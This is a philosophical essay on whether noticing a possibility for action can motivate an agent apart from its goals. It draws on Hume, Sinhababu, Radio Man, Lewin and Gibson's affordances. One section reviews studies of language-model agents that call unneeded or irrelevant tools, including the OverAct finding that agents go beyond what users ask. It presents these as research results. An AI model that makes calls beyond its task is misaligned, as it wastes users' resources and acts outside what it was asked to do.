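# Do newly perceived possibilities for action motivate agents independently of their goals?

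## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Suppose an office manager gives a clerk a label-maker for one shelf of binders. The clerk labels the binders, then the stapler, the drawer it is kept in and the light switch. An hour earlier the clerk had no wish to label any of these. On the usual account of action, an agent wants something, looks for ways to get it and takes the best one it finds. Here the clerk had the means first. The question is whether noticing a new possibility for action can by itself create a tendency to act that nothing the agent already wanted would explain.

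Philosophers have argued about this as a question of motivation. Psychologists and neurologists have studied what happens in people when a usable object comes into view, and computer scientists have seen a similar pattern in language models that use outside software. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, describes a training version that called a tool for 176 of 209 distinct opening messages that needed none. One of these messages, "hi", set off a Wikipedia search. Whether the clerk and the model have anything in common depends on what produced the behaviour, and several ordinary causes could have done so.

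### Terms

An *affordance* is a possibility for action that a thing or situation offers an agent with given abilities, whether or not the agent wants to take it. The word comes from the psychologist James Gibson. A tree that affords climbing to a squirrel may not afford it to a person, and, as McClelland points out in *The Mental Affordance Hypothesis*, a tree is still climbable when the climber doesn't notice. Many writers define the word more narrowly. McClelland adds the condition that perceiving the thing readies the agent to act on it, and Dreyfus and Kelly (2007), in *Heterophenomenology*, define an affordance by how it feels to the person who meets it. Either definition would answer part of the question in advance, since nothing would count as an affordance unless it already had some effect on the agent. The first definition leaves open whether it has any effect. It also applies to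 machines, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for what a model can do given its implementation and its context.

A *solicitation* is an affordance that the agent experiences as inviting the action. Dreyfus and Kelly describe a museum visitor who finds a huge painting right beside her. She feels drawn to step back to get it into view, and does so without deciding to.

A *goal* is a state or activity that the agent was already disposed to bring about before it noticed the new possibility. The timing matters because one can redescribe any deliberate act as satisfying a desire to do exactly that. For example, one could say that the clerk labelled the light switch out of a desire to label it. If that desire arose only when the label-maker arrived, the desire also needs explaining. A *pull* is any tendency towards an action that comes from noticing that the action is possible.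 A very general disposition, such as trying out whatever is new, exists beforehand, but calling it a goal would make every pull towards a new possibility serve a goal by definition. It makes more sense to treat it as curiosity or habit and to check for it separately.

A *language-model agent* is a large language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text) that can act through tools as well as write. To use a tool, the model produces a *tool call*, a structured output such as the name of a search function and a query. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model.

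### How strong is the effect?

A pull may produce only *motor preparation*, which is early activity in the brain and muscles that precedes a movement and can stop before anything moves. McClelland calls this potentiation and defines it by its effects. If seeing an object has potentiated an action, the agent will perform the action unless something suppresses it, and will perform it faster than otherwise. Potentiation also speeds up movements that fit the action and slows down those that conflict with it, so researchers can measure preparation in someone who never touches the object. In an experiment by Tucker and Ellis that McClelland describes, people pressed a left or right button to report which way up an object was, and a teapot handle on the right sped up right-hand presses and slowed left-hand ones.

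A person can perceive an affordance without feeling any urge to act on it. Mitchell (2021), in *Experiencing Mandates*, imagines a diner in front of a dessert trolley. Everything on it looks edible, some of it looks inviting, and the chocolate éclairs seem to demand eating. A diner who has already had enough sees the same desserts as edible but doesn't feel drawn to them. Mitchell also separates feeling invited from feeling moved. Someone recovering from food poisoning may find the bright wrappers in the confectionery aisle inviting and still have no inclination to buy. A person can also feel moved to do something without doing it.

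The strongest effect that perceiving a possibility for action can have is the action itself. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage use whatever is within reach, a condition neurologists call *utilization behaviour*. McClelland's examples include patients who brush their teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is there.

Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others. A faster button press shows that part of the motor system was ready, but the participant may have felt no urge to pick up a teapot. A completed action may come from habit, without any urge. For language-model agents, nearly all the evidence concerns action, because the log records every call. Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity before it writes anything, but that activity is at most an analogue of motor preparation and is not evidence of an urge.

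### Independent of what?

"Independently of the agent's goals" is ambiguous unless we specify which goals are meant and whether reward and curiosity count as goals. The clerk's behaviour has at least four rival explanations, and each needs its own control.

| The pull is independent of | Rival explanation for the clerk | Observation that would remove the rival |
|---|---|---|
| the task in hand | Labels on the drawers help with the filing | The clerk goes on labelling during a job that labels cannot help |
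| standing desires | The clerk likes an orderly office | People who care nothing for order label just as much |
| past reward | Neat work has earned the clerk praise before | The pull appears with an action unlike any that has paid off for the clerk |
| curiosity | The clerk wants to see what the machine prints | The labelling continues when the clerk knows exactly what will come out |

The teapot experiment controls for the participants' current task. Reporting which way up a teapot is gives them no reason to grip it, so their readiness to grip does not come from the task. But they had presumably been gripping handles all their lives, mostly for some purpose, and the experiment did not control for that history. Utilization behaviour goes further, since McClelland reports that patients with it will eat an apple whether or not they are hungry. Hunger is therefore a poor explanation, but years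 of finding apples rewarding could still explain why they eat it.

A response can also be immediate and still depend on the agent's goals. The museum visitor steps back without deciding to, so she may seem to be responding to the painting alone, but Dreyfus and Kelly say that she feels drawn to the right distance given her perceptual needs and desires. If she had come in only to get out of the rain, she might not have stepped back.

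The four claims also can't be ranked so that establishing a higher one establishes those below it. A smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing is not curious about the outcome, but past reward may explain the act completely. A child who presses an unfamiliar button is curious about the outcome, but past reward does not completely explain the act. For trained artificial agents, independence of past reward is the hardest claim to support, because training shaped nearly every disposition they have.

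### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to do the same job twenty times. It has two ways of doing the job, worth 10 and 8 points each time, and it now gains a third worth 7. If it knows all three values and pursues only its goal, it will keep choosing the 10-point option, as it did before, and collect 200 points over the twenty jobs.

Now suppose the agent does not know what the new means is worth. It believes that there is an 80 per cent chance of 7 points and a 20 per cent chance of 13, and that one trial will reveal which. The expected value of that trial is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 13 = 8.2 points, so trying the new means once costs 10 − 8.2 = 1.8 points on average. In return there is a one-in-five chance of gaining 3 extra points on each of the nineteen jobs that remain, which is worth 0.2 × 3 × 19 = 11.4 points. The trial pays, by 9.6 points. With only three jobs left after it, the agent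 would break even, and with fewer it should leave the new means alone. So a first use proves nothing about a pull, since an agent that cares only about its score would make it too. (If results vary from one use to the next, several trials may be sensible; there are formulas for how many.)

The trial scores 7 points, so each later use of the new means earns 3 points less than the old means would. Suppose the agent still uses the new means on five of the remaining nineteen jobs and loses 15 points. The question is about this surplus of five uses.

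The example includes the old second-best means, worth 8, as a comparison for the new means, worth 7. Agents make mistakes, and if they make worse mistakes less often, the agent should mistakenly use the old second-best more often than the new means. Using the new means five times and the old second-best once would not fit that pattern, though it could still be luck in a single run of nineteen jobs.

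The size of the surplus also depends on what the score counts. Suppose the 7 covers only the filing, but the clerk also gets 4 points' worth of pleasure from printing labels. The label-maker is then worth 11, and using it is sensible. A surplus exists only relative to a list of what the agent values. If we could add to that list without limit, we could make any choice come out best, so the list is restricted to what the agent was disposed towards beforehand.

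### The test, and two things that can spoil it

The example suggests comparing the same agent, pursuing the same goal, with and without an option that cannot serve the goal better than what the agent already has. The condition without the option is meant to establish that the agent could reach the goal anyway.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, ran the test on six language models released in 2024 and 2025. They wrote 500 general-knowledge questions in ten domains and put each one to each model twice, once with no tool and once with a tool from the same domain that could not produce the answer. For example, a model might have to say which planet is closest to the Sun when it had a tool for looking up current astronomical data. The models were not told to use the tool or to avoid it. Without it they answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly.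 With it they called it in about a quarter of the trials on average, ranging from 2.4 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B to 76 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Each question ran only once per condition, but that matters little for a gap of that size. Whatever makes Llama call the tool is therefore not equally strong in every language model.

The requirement that the option cannot help the agent reach its goal is hard to meet outside a purpose-built test. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that go beyond what the user asked for, found that their excess tool calls mostly fetched more information closely related to the request and seldom involved unrelated tools. Such an agent may simply be pursuing its existing goal too thoroughly.

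Even when the option clearly cannot help, using it counts towards the surplus only if the agent could have known it wouldn't help and did not think it was supposed to use the option.

Error is the more obvious confound. An agent that overrates a tool, or underrates its own ability, will call the tool in pursuit of its goal but misjudge whether the call will help. *SMART* (2025) treats *tool overuse*, meaning calls for tasks that the model would complete correctly without the tool, as this kind of error, and offers training data that contrast what models do well with what they do badly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gave models only irrelevant tools. Leading models still called one in 19.8 per cent of cases on average, which the paper tentatively attributes to weak reasoning.

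Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, give evidence against the simple version of that explanation, in which the model lacks information about whether it needs a tool. They first had six open models attempt each task without tools to see which tasks needed one. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the need from a model's internal activity just before it began to write. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Yet Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The information was present in the model, but the process that chose the output may not have used it. Error therefore remains a possible explanation, if it means failing to use information rather than lacking it.

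The other confound is that the agent may infer it is meant to use what it has been given. The manager gave the clerk the label-maker, and the clerk may reasonably have taken that as a request for labels. The clerk already had the goal of doing what the manager wants, so labelling for this reason shows no independence from goals. A language model with a tool in its instructions is in much the same position. Paturi and colleagues found that some of the models they tested read the tool as a limit on their job. Given a weather tool, one model correctly identified an anemometer but replied that it could only provide weather information. When the researchers added a short instruction that tools were optional and did not restrict what the model might answer, Llama's rate of correct answers with the useless tool present rose from 38.0 to 83.6 per cent.

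That result concerns answers, however. Paturi and colleagues report the instruction's effect on calls only for questions where the tool was needed. On those questions, GPT-OSS 20B's call rate fell from 94.4 to 72.4 per cent, so telling a model that tools are optional can change how often it calls them. But when Sun and colleagues told models to use tools "only if necessary", the models behaved almost exactly as they did without that instruction. The wording may have been too weak, but if the calls came mainly from a belief that the user wanted them, even a weak correction should have removed more of them than it did.

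## Can the thought of a possible action move someone who has no desire for it?

The best-known philosophical theory of motivation, which goes back to David Hume, seems to rule out a pull toward action that is independent of the agent's goals. If such a pull is impossible, an experiment with a useless tool can't reveal one. On Hume's theory, a clerk who gets a label-maker and labels a light switch must want something that the label will bring about. The label-maker's arrival only showed the clerk a way to get it. Versions of the theory differ, however, over what counts as a desire and whether the desire has to come first.

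### The Humean theory

In section 2.3.3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning alone cannot make anyone act, and he calls reason "the slave of the passions". We reason either to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what he owes, and the total matters to him only because he has a further purpose. Learning that one thing causes another has no effect on us if we care about neither. Hume also argues that a passion (his word for a desire or emotion) does not describe the world, so it cannot be false and reasoning cannot refute it.

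Noticing that an action is possible means learning about causes and effects, for example that pressing a key prints a label. On Hume's view, this discovery should not motivate someone who cares about neither labels nor anything they lead to. But he allows that a desire can begin when we notice its object, since he says the prospect of pleasure from an object is enough to make us feel drawn to it. In section 2.3.9 he also allows that hunger and the wish to see an enemy punished come from an instinct he calls "perfectly unaccountable".

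Michael Smith gave the theory its standard modern defence in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using the idea of *direction of fit*. Beliefs have to match the world, so someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will normally stop believing it on seeing an empty shelf. Someone who wants milk in the fridge will normally still want it and may go out to buy some, because a desire disposes its owner to make the world match it. Smith then reasons that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to match, and that such a state is a desire. A belief can't be such a state because it has the opposite direction of fit.

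Some critics reply that one state could have both directions of fit. They call it a "besire", and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists it among the main challenges to the Humean theory. Seeing a dessert as inviting seems a good candidate, since it seems both to describe the dessert and to draw the diner towards it. Smith answers that the belief can occur without the desire, since a depressed person may still believe that an action is right but have lost all inclination to do it. Mitchell's example of a shopper with food poisoning, who finds the sweets inviting but has no inclination to buy them, suggests that the same can happen with perception.

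A bigger limitation is that Smith's argument concerns only the moment of action. Someone who sees an éclair and reaches for it has a desire at that moment, but the argument holds whether they have had it for ten years or half a second. Smith even allows that a belief can produce a desire, as when someone decides that an act is right and, being rational, comes to want to do it.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, objects that if the thought of a possible action could move someone who has no desire for it, reason would be the master of the passions. He keeps the claim that action requires a desire and, at most, a belief about how to satisfy it. He adds that reasoning can change a desire only if it started from one. He defends both as empirical claims about human beings and thinks that other kinds of agents might work differently.

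His version explains how a newly noticed possibility can move someone without any new desire. It can make her think she is more likely to get what she already wants, and her motivation rises with that probability. It can also draw her attention to a means she knew about but wasn't considering. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, gives the example of a traveller who knows that a certain bus goes to the station but will not board it unless he thinks of this in time. Finally, a vivid sight or mental image can strengthen an existing desire. Sinhababu blames this effect for the hours he spent on Facebook instead of writing, because his friends' posts were in front of him and the benefits of a finished article were not.

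The idea about vividness comes from Hume, whose main illustration is a vote in ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and he reported that it would be very advantageous and very unjust. They rejected the plan unanimously. Hume doubted that this showed an exceptional love of justice. He thought the Athenians would have felt more tempted if they had known what the plan was, because "advantage" is hard to picture. The story does not test this idea, since the Athenians never voted with that knowledge.

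Neither of Sinhababu's two principles rules out a perception creating a desire. The principle about new desires applies to reasoning, and a craving that starts at the sight of a dessert trolley is not the conclusion of any reasoning. To rule out motivation that doesn't depend on goals, a Humean must also claim that perception strengthens existing desires but never creates new ones. Many of Sinhababu's examples fit this claim, but they can't establish it, because in most of them (hunger, fear of spiders, fear of heights) the desire or aversion was plainly there beforehand.

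### Radio Man

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss assume that the agent in this case, Radio Man, acts intentionally, because his beliefs and his other desires guide what he does. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. They also assume that he has no feeling in favour of turning radios on.

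Most philosophers of action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, begin by distinguishing normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are what the agent takes to favour it. Quinn's conclusion is about normative reasons. He holds that the strange state may help explain why he turns on a radio but does nothing to make doing so sensible. Turning it on would be sensible only if he also thought that it would lead to something good or avoid something bad. He is arguing against the view that a desire, understood simply as a disposition to act, can justify the action it leads to.

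Some defenders of desire-based views reply that Radio Man does want the radios on. On a purely motivational account, such as Robert Stalnaker's, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and Radio Man has that disposition. A defender who also thinks that desires give reasons has to accept that Radio Man has a slight reason to turn the radios on. This sounds odd but may be tolerable, since people often say "no reason" when they mean "no reason worth acting on".

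Smithies and Weiss instead deny that Radio Man has a desire. They argue that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for them to believe so on reflection, and if Radio Man reflected on what he was doing, he would find nothing to be said for it. A feeling of attraction passes this test because it presents its object in a positive light and the person can notice it. They therefore define basic desires as such feelings, or dispositions to have them. Smith's answer is similar, but his explanation is that Radio Man would not like the result.

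These replies protect the link between desires and reasons, but they weaken the claim that only desires motivate. Smithies and Weiss accept that a creature with no feelings could have states that move it just as ours move us. On their definition, Radio Man is a case of motivation without desire. Sinhababu can avoid that result because his theory is about intentional action, and he holds that compulsive behaviour without the usual pleasure and displeasure isn't intentional. But a pull, as defined here, includes urges and behaviour of any kind, so Radio Man would still have one.

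Quinn was unsure whether Radio Man's state was a desire and deliberately left the question open. The case also leaves open whether Radio Man has a goal. If he goes into rooms because they contain radios, as Smithies and Weiss assume, then he was disposed to bring about a certain result before he saw any particular radio, and that is a goal, however pointless. In Quinn's description, though, seeing a nearby radio prompts him to act. Such a man might never cross the road to find a radio, and might be content in a house without one. His disposition would exist beforehand only in the sense that a habit does. It would also help to know whether he is satisfied when somebody else turns the radio on, since that would show whether he was after the result or the act.

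The case also can't show that anyone is like this, because Quinn stipulated it. It shows at most that we can describe such a person without contradiction.

### Wanting something without seeing any good in it

Quinn's demand for a thought of something good has a precedent in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we asked what he wants it for, and he replied that it was for nothing and that he saw nothing desirable about it, we would no longer understand what he meant by "want". Almost any answer would do, including that he enjoys the smell, but he has to be able to say what is desirable about the mud.

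KALW's *Weird Wants* (2023), the page for a radio discussion, traces the same idea to Thomas Aquinas and raises the worry that people sometimes seem to want things because they are pointless or forbidden. Anscombe could reply that breaking a rule is fun and that fun is desirable. But "desirable" might then cover whatever anyone wants, in which case the requirement would exclude nothing.

Anscombe's requirement applies to wanting, not to everything a person does intentionally. She accepts "for no particular reason" as a real answer to "Why did you do that?", just as "none" is a real answer to "How much money is in your pocket?" Someone who doodles during a meeting acts intentionally but may have nothing to say in favour of doodling. So the requirement allows for a pull, and implies only that we should hesitate to call it a want.

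Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) gives more familiar cases. People in the grip of an emotion jump for joy, ruffle the hair of someone they love, or scratch out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. Hursthouse argues that such acts are often intentional, that the agent doesn't do them to achieve anything, and that the agent would not have done them without the emotion. Someone who scratches out the eyes in a photograph doesn't believe that she is hurting anyone. If Hursthouse is right, some intentional acts don't stem from a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it.

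Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* defends Donald Davidson's analysis of intentional action in terms of pairs of desires and beliefs, arguing that every supposed arational action either fits the analysis or isn't intentional. Sinhababu argues that the analysis fits Sabine Döring's example of a man who kicks a table in anger. He suggests that anger includes a desire to act violently, and that kicking the table is a way of acting violently rather than a means to some later result. This is plausible for the table but less so for the photograph, because the woman wants to damage this particular face and kicking a table would not satisfy her.

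However that dispute is resolved, arational actions are weak evidence that a possibility can motivate someone by itself. The agent was already angry or grieving, and the photograph within reach provided a way to act on that feeling. A person with no strong feelings about the face in the photograph would leave it alone. The cases do show that an act can be intentional without aiming at any further result, so an observer who cannot find an act's purpose should not conclude that nothing in the agent explains it.

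### When did the desire begin?

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that there is a desire behind every intentional act, but argues that being able to name the desire afterwards doesn't show that it explains the act. If someone saves money because she will need it when she is old, we can say that she wants to provide for her old age, but only because the thought of her future needs moved her. The desire follows logically from the fact that she was moved, so it can't explain why she was moved. Nagel does not deny that some desires, such as hunger, explain actions.

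Nagel's point also applies to the clerk's supposed desire to label the light switch. If "desire" means whatever state motivates an action, a usage that PhilPapers describes as common in philosophy, then no behaviour could count against the Humean thesis. Agents would count as acting on desires whether or not a perceived possibility had moved them independently of their goals. The Humean thesis is therefore a trivial answer to the question here unless it says that the desire existed before the perception.

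*Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a view that Nagel described but did not adopt: all motivation involves desire, but desires do not come before reasoning. On this view, too, finding that someone has a desire when they act does not show where the desire came from.

Sinhababu has a partial answer to the charge that his theory is trivial. He holds that a desire, besides motivating its owner, makes them pleased at the prospect of getting its object and displeased at the prospect of not getting it. It also directs their attention to things connected with the object, and vivid images strengthen it. A state that moved someone without any of these features would refute his theory, at least if the resulting act were intentional, so the theory is not trivial. But these features don't show when the desire began. A craving for éclairs that began five seconds ago also directs attention and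 causes disappointment at the news that the éclairs have run out.

Sinhababu discusses a case from Stephen Darwall in which a woman called Roberta learns how much other people are suffering, is shocked, and forms a desire to help. Darwall holds that this desire did not come from any earlier one. Sinhababu replies that her shock is evidence that she was averse to suffering all along, because beliefs alone are not upsetting. His reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since learning about the suffering could have produced the aversion and the shock together. Better evidence would come from her earlier life, for example if a neighbour's troubles had always upset her.

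Another way to test whether perception only strengthens existing desires is to vary the desire. Sinhababu says that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly the person represents its object. If we take this literally, the pull equals the strength of the desire multiplied by vividness. Suppose that three diners rate their wish for dessert before anyone mentions it, and then either read a plain menu (vividness 1) or see the dessert trolley (vividness 3). The last column shows the rival hypothesis, that the trolley adds a fixed 2 points to the pull however much the diner wanted dessert. All the numbers are invented.

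| Wish for dessert beforehand | Pull from the menu | Pull from the trolley if vividness multiplies desire | Pull from the trolley if seeing it adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The diner who starts with no desire is the most informative. If vividness only multiplied existing desire, this diner would feel no pull, so a clear pull would show that perception had added something, though both effects could operate together. It is hard to establish that someone starts with no desire, because a person may like sweet things without wanting one at the moment. A researcher who counts that standing liking as the earlier desire needs evidence for it beyond the fact that the diner has just reached for an éclair.

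### Imagination, incentives and inclination

Bernard Williams keeps the Humean starting point but treats what a person wants as much less fixed. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argues that someone has a reason to do a thing only if sound deliberation could lead to it from her "motivational set", which includes her desires, values, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response. Besides finding means to an end, deliberation can involve working out what the end would consist of, such as what would count as an entertaining evening. Williams adds that imagination can create new possibilities and new desires. It can also remove desires, as when someone pictures a long-planned move to the country in enough detail to stop wanting it.

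A desire of this kind may depend on earlier goals at first and become independent of them later. Take a woman who wants an entertaining evening, passes a climbing wall, pictures herself on it and now wants to climb. At first the new desire may depend entirely on the old one, so that she would lose it if she heard that climbing was dull. A month later she may want to climb even on evenings when she isn't looking for entertainment. The desire came from an earlier goal but no longer depends on it. Williams's account allows for this, and he says that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. The old motivational set explains less of the new desire in cases that are closer to conversion.

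Williams holds that a new possibility gets its appeal when the person imagines what acting on it would be like. Christine Korsgaard and Tamar Schapiro, both Kantians, think the appeal comes from how the object appears to the agent. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard defines an *incentive* as a representation of an object that already carries motivational force. The object may be in front of the agent or only a possibility the agent has in mind. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase, and instinct determines what it does next. A person can notice the incentive and ask whether to act on it.

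In *The Nature of Inclination* (2009), Schapiro argues that when a person feels like doing something they have not decided to do, part of them is already responding to the object as an animal would, because the object appears to call for a certain action. She rejects the views that an inclination is a blind push or a judgement that the action would be good. The person as a whole still has to decide whether to go along with the inclination. A person can therefore feel inclined to do something that serves none of the aims they have chosen.

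This pull is independent of the agent's current task and of every end the agent has adopted. But something in the agent still explains it, since the cat chases mice and ignores doorstops because of its instincts. The cat was disposed to chase small moving things before this mouse appeared, so chasing them may well be a goal by the definition used here. Korsgaard and Schapiro show how a person can feel drawn to act against her considered aims, but not that a possibility can move an agent who has no instinct or appetite for it.

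Humeans reverse this explanation, holding that the object seems to call for action because the person already wants something. *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu 2016) argues that moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person as food stands out to a hungry one, because desire directs attention. Mitchell's example of the diner who has had enough supports this explanation for food, since the desserts stop being inviting when the appetite goes. The convalescent shopper fits less well, though perhaps a general liking for sweets survives the illness. Examples involving food are poorly suited to answering the experiential question of whether objects can solicit action from people who have no appetite or liking for them.

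### Can an affordance be a reason?

If noticing an affordance could give an agent a reason to act independently of any desire, the Humean theory would be false. Starzak and Schlicht (2023), in *Can affordances be reasons?*, develop a proposal of this kind, though as a research programme rather than a finished argument. They start from the view that reasons are facts, not mental states. For example, a doctor tells Mathilde to fast because she will have an operation the next day. The fact that she will have the operation justifies her fasting, can motivate her to fast, and explains why she turns down a dinner invitation. An affordance may also be a fact that can serve as a reason. Whether a cup is graspable depends on the size of the agent's hand, but it is still an objective fact.

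Affordances alone explain behaviour poorly. The clerk's stapler can be labelled, but it can also be opened, thrown or used as a paperweight, and all of this was equally true the day before. The possibility of labelling the stapler doesn't explain why the clerk labelled it instead of throwing it. To explain why the clerk did so today, we also need to know that the clerk noticed the possibility. Starzak and Schlicht recognise the problem of selection among possible actions and say that affordances explain behaviour best in very simple organisms, which may face only one possibility at a time. These organisms are also the least likely to act for reasons of their own.

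Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein explain how more complex agents select among possible actions by appealing to the agents' concerns. On their view, a thirsty agent is drawn to drink from a glass of water, and an agent who wants to go in is drawn to pull the door handle. Starzak and Schlicht find this insufficient because it leaves out how the agent understands the situation. American letter boxes and litter bins permit roughly the same movements, so someone who wants to post a letter also has to know about the postal system.

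They don't require the agent to think its reasons through, since a footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender has no time to do so. They suggest that suitable background attitudes are enough, and these can include habits and skills acquired through practice. They treat learning as important because an agent that repeats what turned out well and drops what turned out badly is evaluating outcomes from its own point of view.

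Each of these additions makes the proposal more plausible as an account of reasons but less useful as an example of goal-independent motivation. Thirst and the wish to go in are desires the agent already had, and habits that survive because they turned out well depend on past reward. An affordance may then be the fact the agent acts on, but it motivates the agent because of those desires and that history.

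Starzak and Schlicht also argue that an affordance can be a normative reason, but only relative to a standard such as morality, the agent's desires or biological survival. None of these gives Radio Man a reason to turn on a radio just because it can be turned on.

An affordance motivates in its own right only if it can move an agent without help from the agent's concerns or training. Some philosophers say that certain objects solicit actions so strongly that they seem to draw the actions out of the body. Starzak and Schlicht reply that nobody has yet convincingly explained how an object could do this.

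## Do objects call for action whatever the perceiver cares about?

The idea that objects can prompt people to act is older than the word "affordance". In a 1926 essay, the psychologist Kurt Lewin observed that stairs tempt a two-year-old to climb up and jump down, and doors tempt the child to open and slam them. He called this property *Aufforderungscharakter*. According to *Designing Smart Objects to Support Affording Situations*, the term has been translated into English as "demand character", "invitation character" and "prompt character".

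Most writers since Lewin agree that an object attracts someone to act only if they already care about something it offers. Lewin used a child's needs to explain why the child starts climbing stairs on first seeing them, although the attraction seems independent of earlier goals. Itches, pains and sudden noises are the main exceptions these writers have to deal with.

### The postbox

Lewin's best-known example is a man who sets out to post a letter. The first postbox he passes catches his attention, and he posts the letter there. Later postboxes do not attract him. Lewin used the example against psychologists who explained such behaviour by association. On their theory, posting the letter should have strengthened the link between postboxes and posting, so the second box should have attracted the man at least as much as the first. Lewin concluded that the attraction came from the man's intention,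 which works like a temporary need and goes away once he has carried it out.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the man's possibilities for action changed along with his need. Once he has posted his only letter, he has nothing to put in the second box. A better comparison would be a man who is also carrying a letter that he doesn't want to send until next week. If the second postbox didn't attract him either, what he wanted would have to explain it, since he could still post something.

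Lewin thought that saying a person has a certain need was, up to a point, equivalent to saying that certain objects attract them. But if our only evidence that the child needs to climb is that stairs attract it, the need doesn't explain the attraction. Nagel raises the same objection to desires that we attribute to people only after they act.

Kurt Koffka, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, took up Lewin's idea in 1935. He wrote that fruit says "Eat me" and water says "Drink me", but he did not think they have this effect on everyone all the time. He distinguished the physical postbox from the postbox as a person experiences it. Only the experienced postbox has a demand character, and only while the person needs to post a letter.

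In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson says that he derived his concept from demand character, with the crucial difference that an affordance remains when the observer's needs change. For him there is only the real postbox, and its affordance of posting letters exists for any letter-writer in a community with a postal system.

Gibson's claim is about whether a possibility for action exists, and a possibility can exist without attracting anyone, so the claim doesn't imply that objects call for action whatever the perceiver cares about. He allows that people's needs affect which affordances they notice, and he finds it unsurprising that someone with a letter to post feels a special attraction to a postbox. Koffka could have accepted both points. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a demand character as a felt pull, and so as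 something mental, whereas an affordance is a feature of the environment.

Gibson left any pull toward action out of his definition of affordances because he didn't want them to be causes of behaviour. As Rob Withagen and colleagues explain in *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), he was arguing against mechanistic theories that treat the environment as a collection of causes acting on the animal. He thought that animals regulate their own behaviour in relation to what is possible.

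### Why only some possibilities invite action

People act on very few of the possibilities around them, and Gibson's theory doesn't explain how they select those few, a problem that Starzak and Schlicht recognise. Withagen and colleagues answer that affordances can invite behaviour as well as permit it. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* sets out their hypothesis that some affordances invite action under certain conditions, and that the invitation depends on the relation between the agent and the environment. In *The Field of Invitations*, Withagen (2023) distinguishes affordances from invitations more sharply. The concept of an affordance helps us judge whether an animal's behaviour suits its surroundings, but to understand some behaviour we also need to know what invited it.

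Rietveld and Kiverstein, who appeal to the agent's concerns, draw a similar distinction, between a landscape and a field of affordances. Maiese (2021) explains in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder* that the landscape contains everything the surroundings allow an agent with certain abilities to do, whether or not the agent is doing any of it. The field contains only the possibilities the agent is responsive to at the moment. When a possibility enters the field, the agent's body becomes ready to act. The landscape can stay the same all day while the field changes as the agent gets hungry or tired.

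On this view, an object's invitation and the perceiver's need may be one thing described in two ways. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (2013), a paper on a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, gives the example of a cup of tea on the desk. A person who attends to the tea finds that it invites a sip, but if they attend to themselves, they find that they are thirsty. Dreyfus takes the same view of food. In a passage Watzl quotes, his example of a solicitation is the attraction of an apple "when I'm hungry".

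Dings (2018), in *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action*, argues most explicitly that an affordance solicits action only if it is relevant to the agent's concerns. He adds that the kind of concern affects how the solicitation feels, including how forceful it is and how far the agent experiences it as its own. This would explain why a smoker who has decided to quit can still feel drawn to a cigarette but experience the attraction as alien (the example is not Dings's).

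If this is right, objects pull on us only when we have a relevant concern. But concerns can be as uninformative as Lewin's needs. Dings conceives of them as bodily forms of responsiveness, so we could attribute a concern with pens to someone just because they fiddle with every pen within reach. Thirst is a more informative concern, because we can predict it from the hours since someone's last drink.

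The word "concern" can also cover things that are not goals. Maiese lists habits and past experience, along with concerns, among the factors that determine an agent's field. A clerk might reach for a stapler out of habit when there is nothing to staple, and the solicitation would then depend on the clerk's history but not on any goal. So variation in solicitations from person to person does not show that they come from what each person wants.

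*Grasping the Situation* (2024) raises another difficulty. If we explain which possibilities stand out by appealing to the agent's goals and interests, we still have to explain why those goals and interests are relevant at that moment. Nobody who sees a chair reviews everything they care about to find what applies. Presumably, what they see helps determine which goals and interests become relevant. A tired person who is busy with something else may not think of resting until they see the chair. The pull towards the chair is then independent of their current task, but it still depends on a standing desire to rest. Like Sinhababu's traveller, who has to think of the bus in time, the tired person has gained an occasion to act on a desire they already had.

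### Opportunity, invitation and demand

Mitchell thinks there are two kinds of solicitation, whereas the discussion so far has treated solicitations as one kind of experience that varies in strength. The dessert trolley example shows the difference between an opportunity to eat, an invitation to eat and a demand to eat. The example of the shopper recovering from food poisoning shows that someone can experience an invitation without any motivation to accept it. Mitchell adds the example of a vegetarian on holiday who sees a brash television advertisement for beef burgers. He experiences it as positively inviting him to buy one, but he is unmoved.

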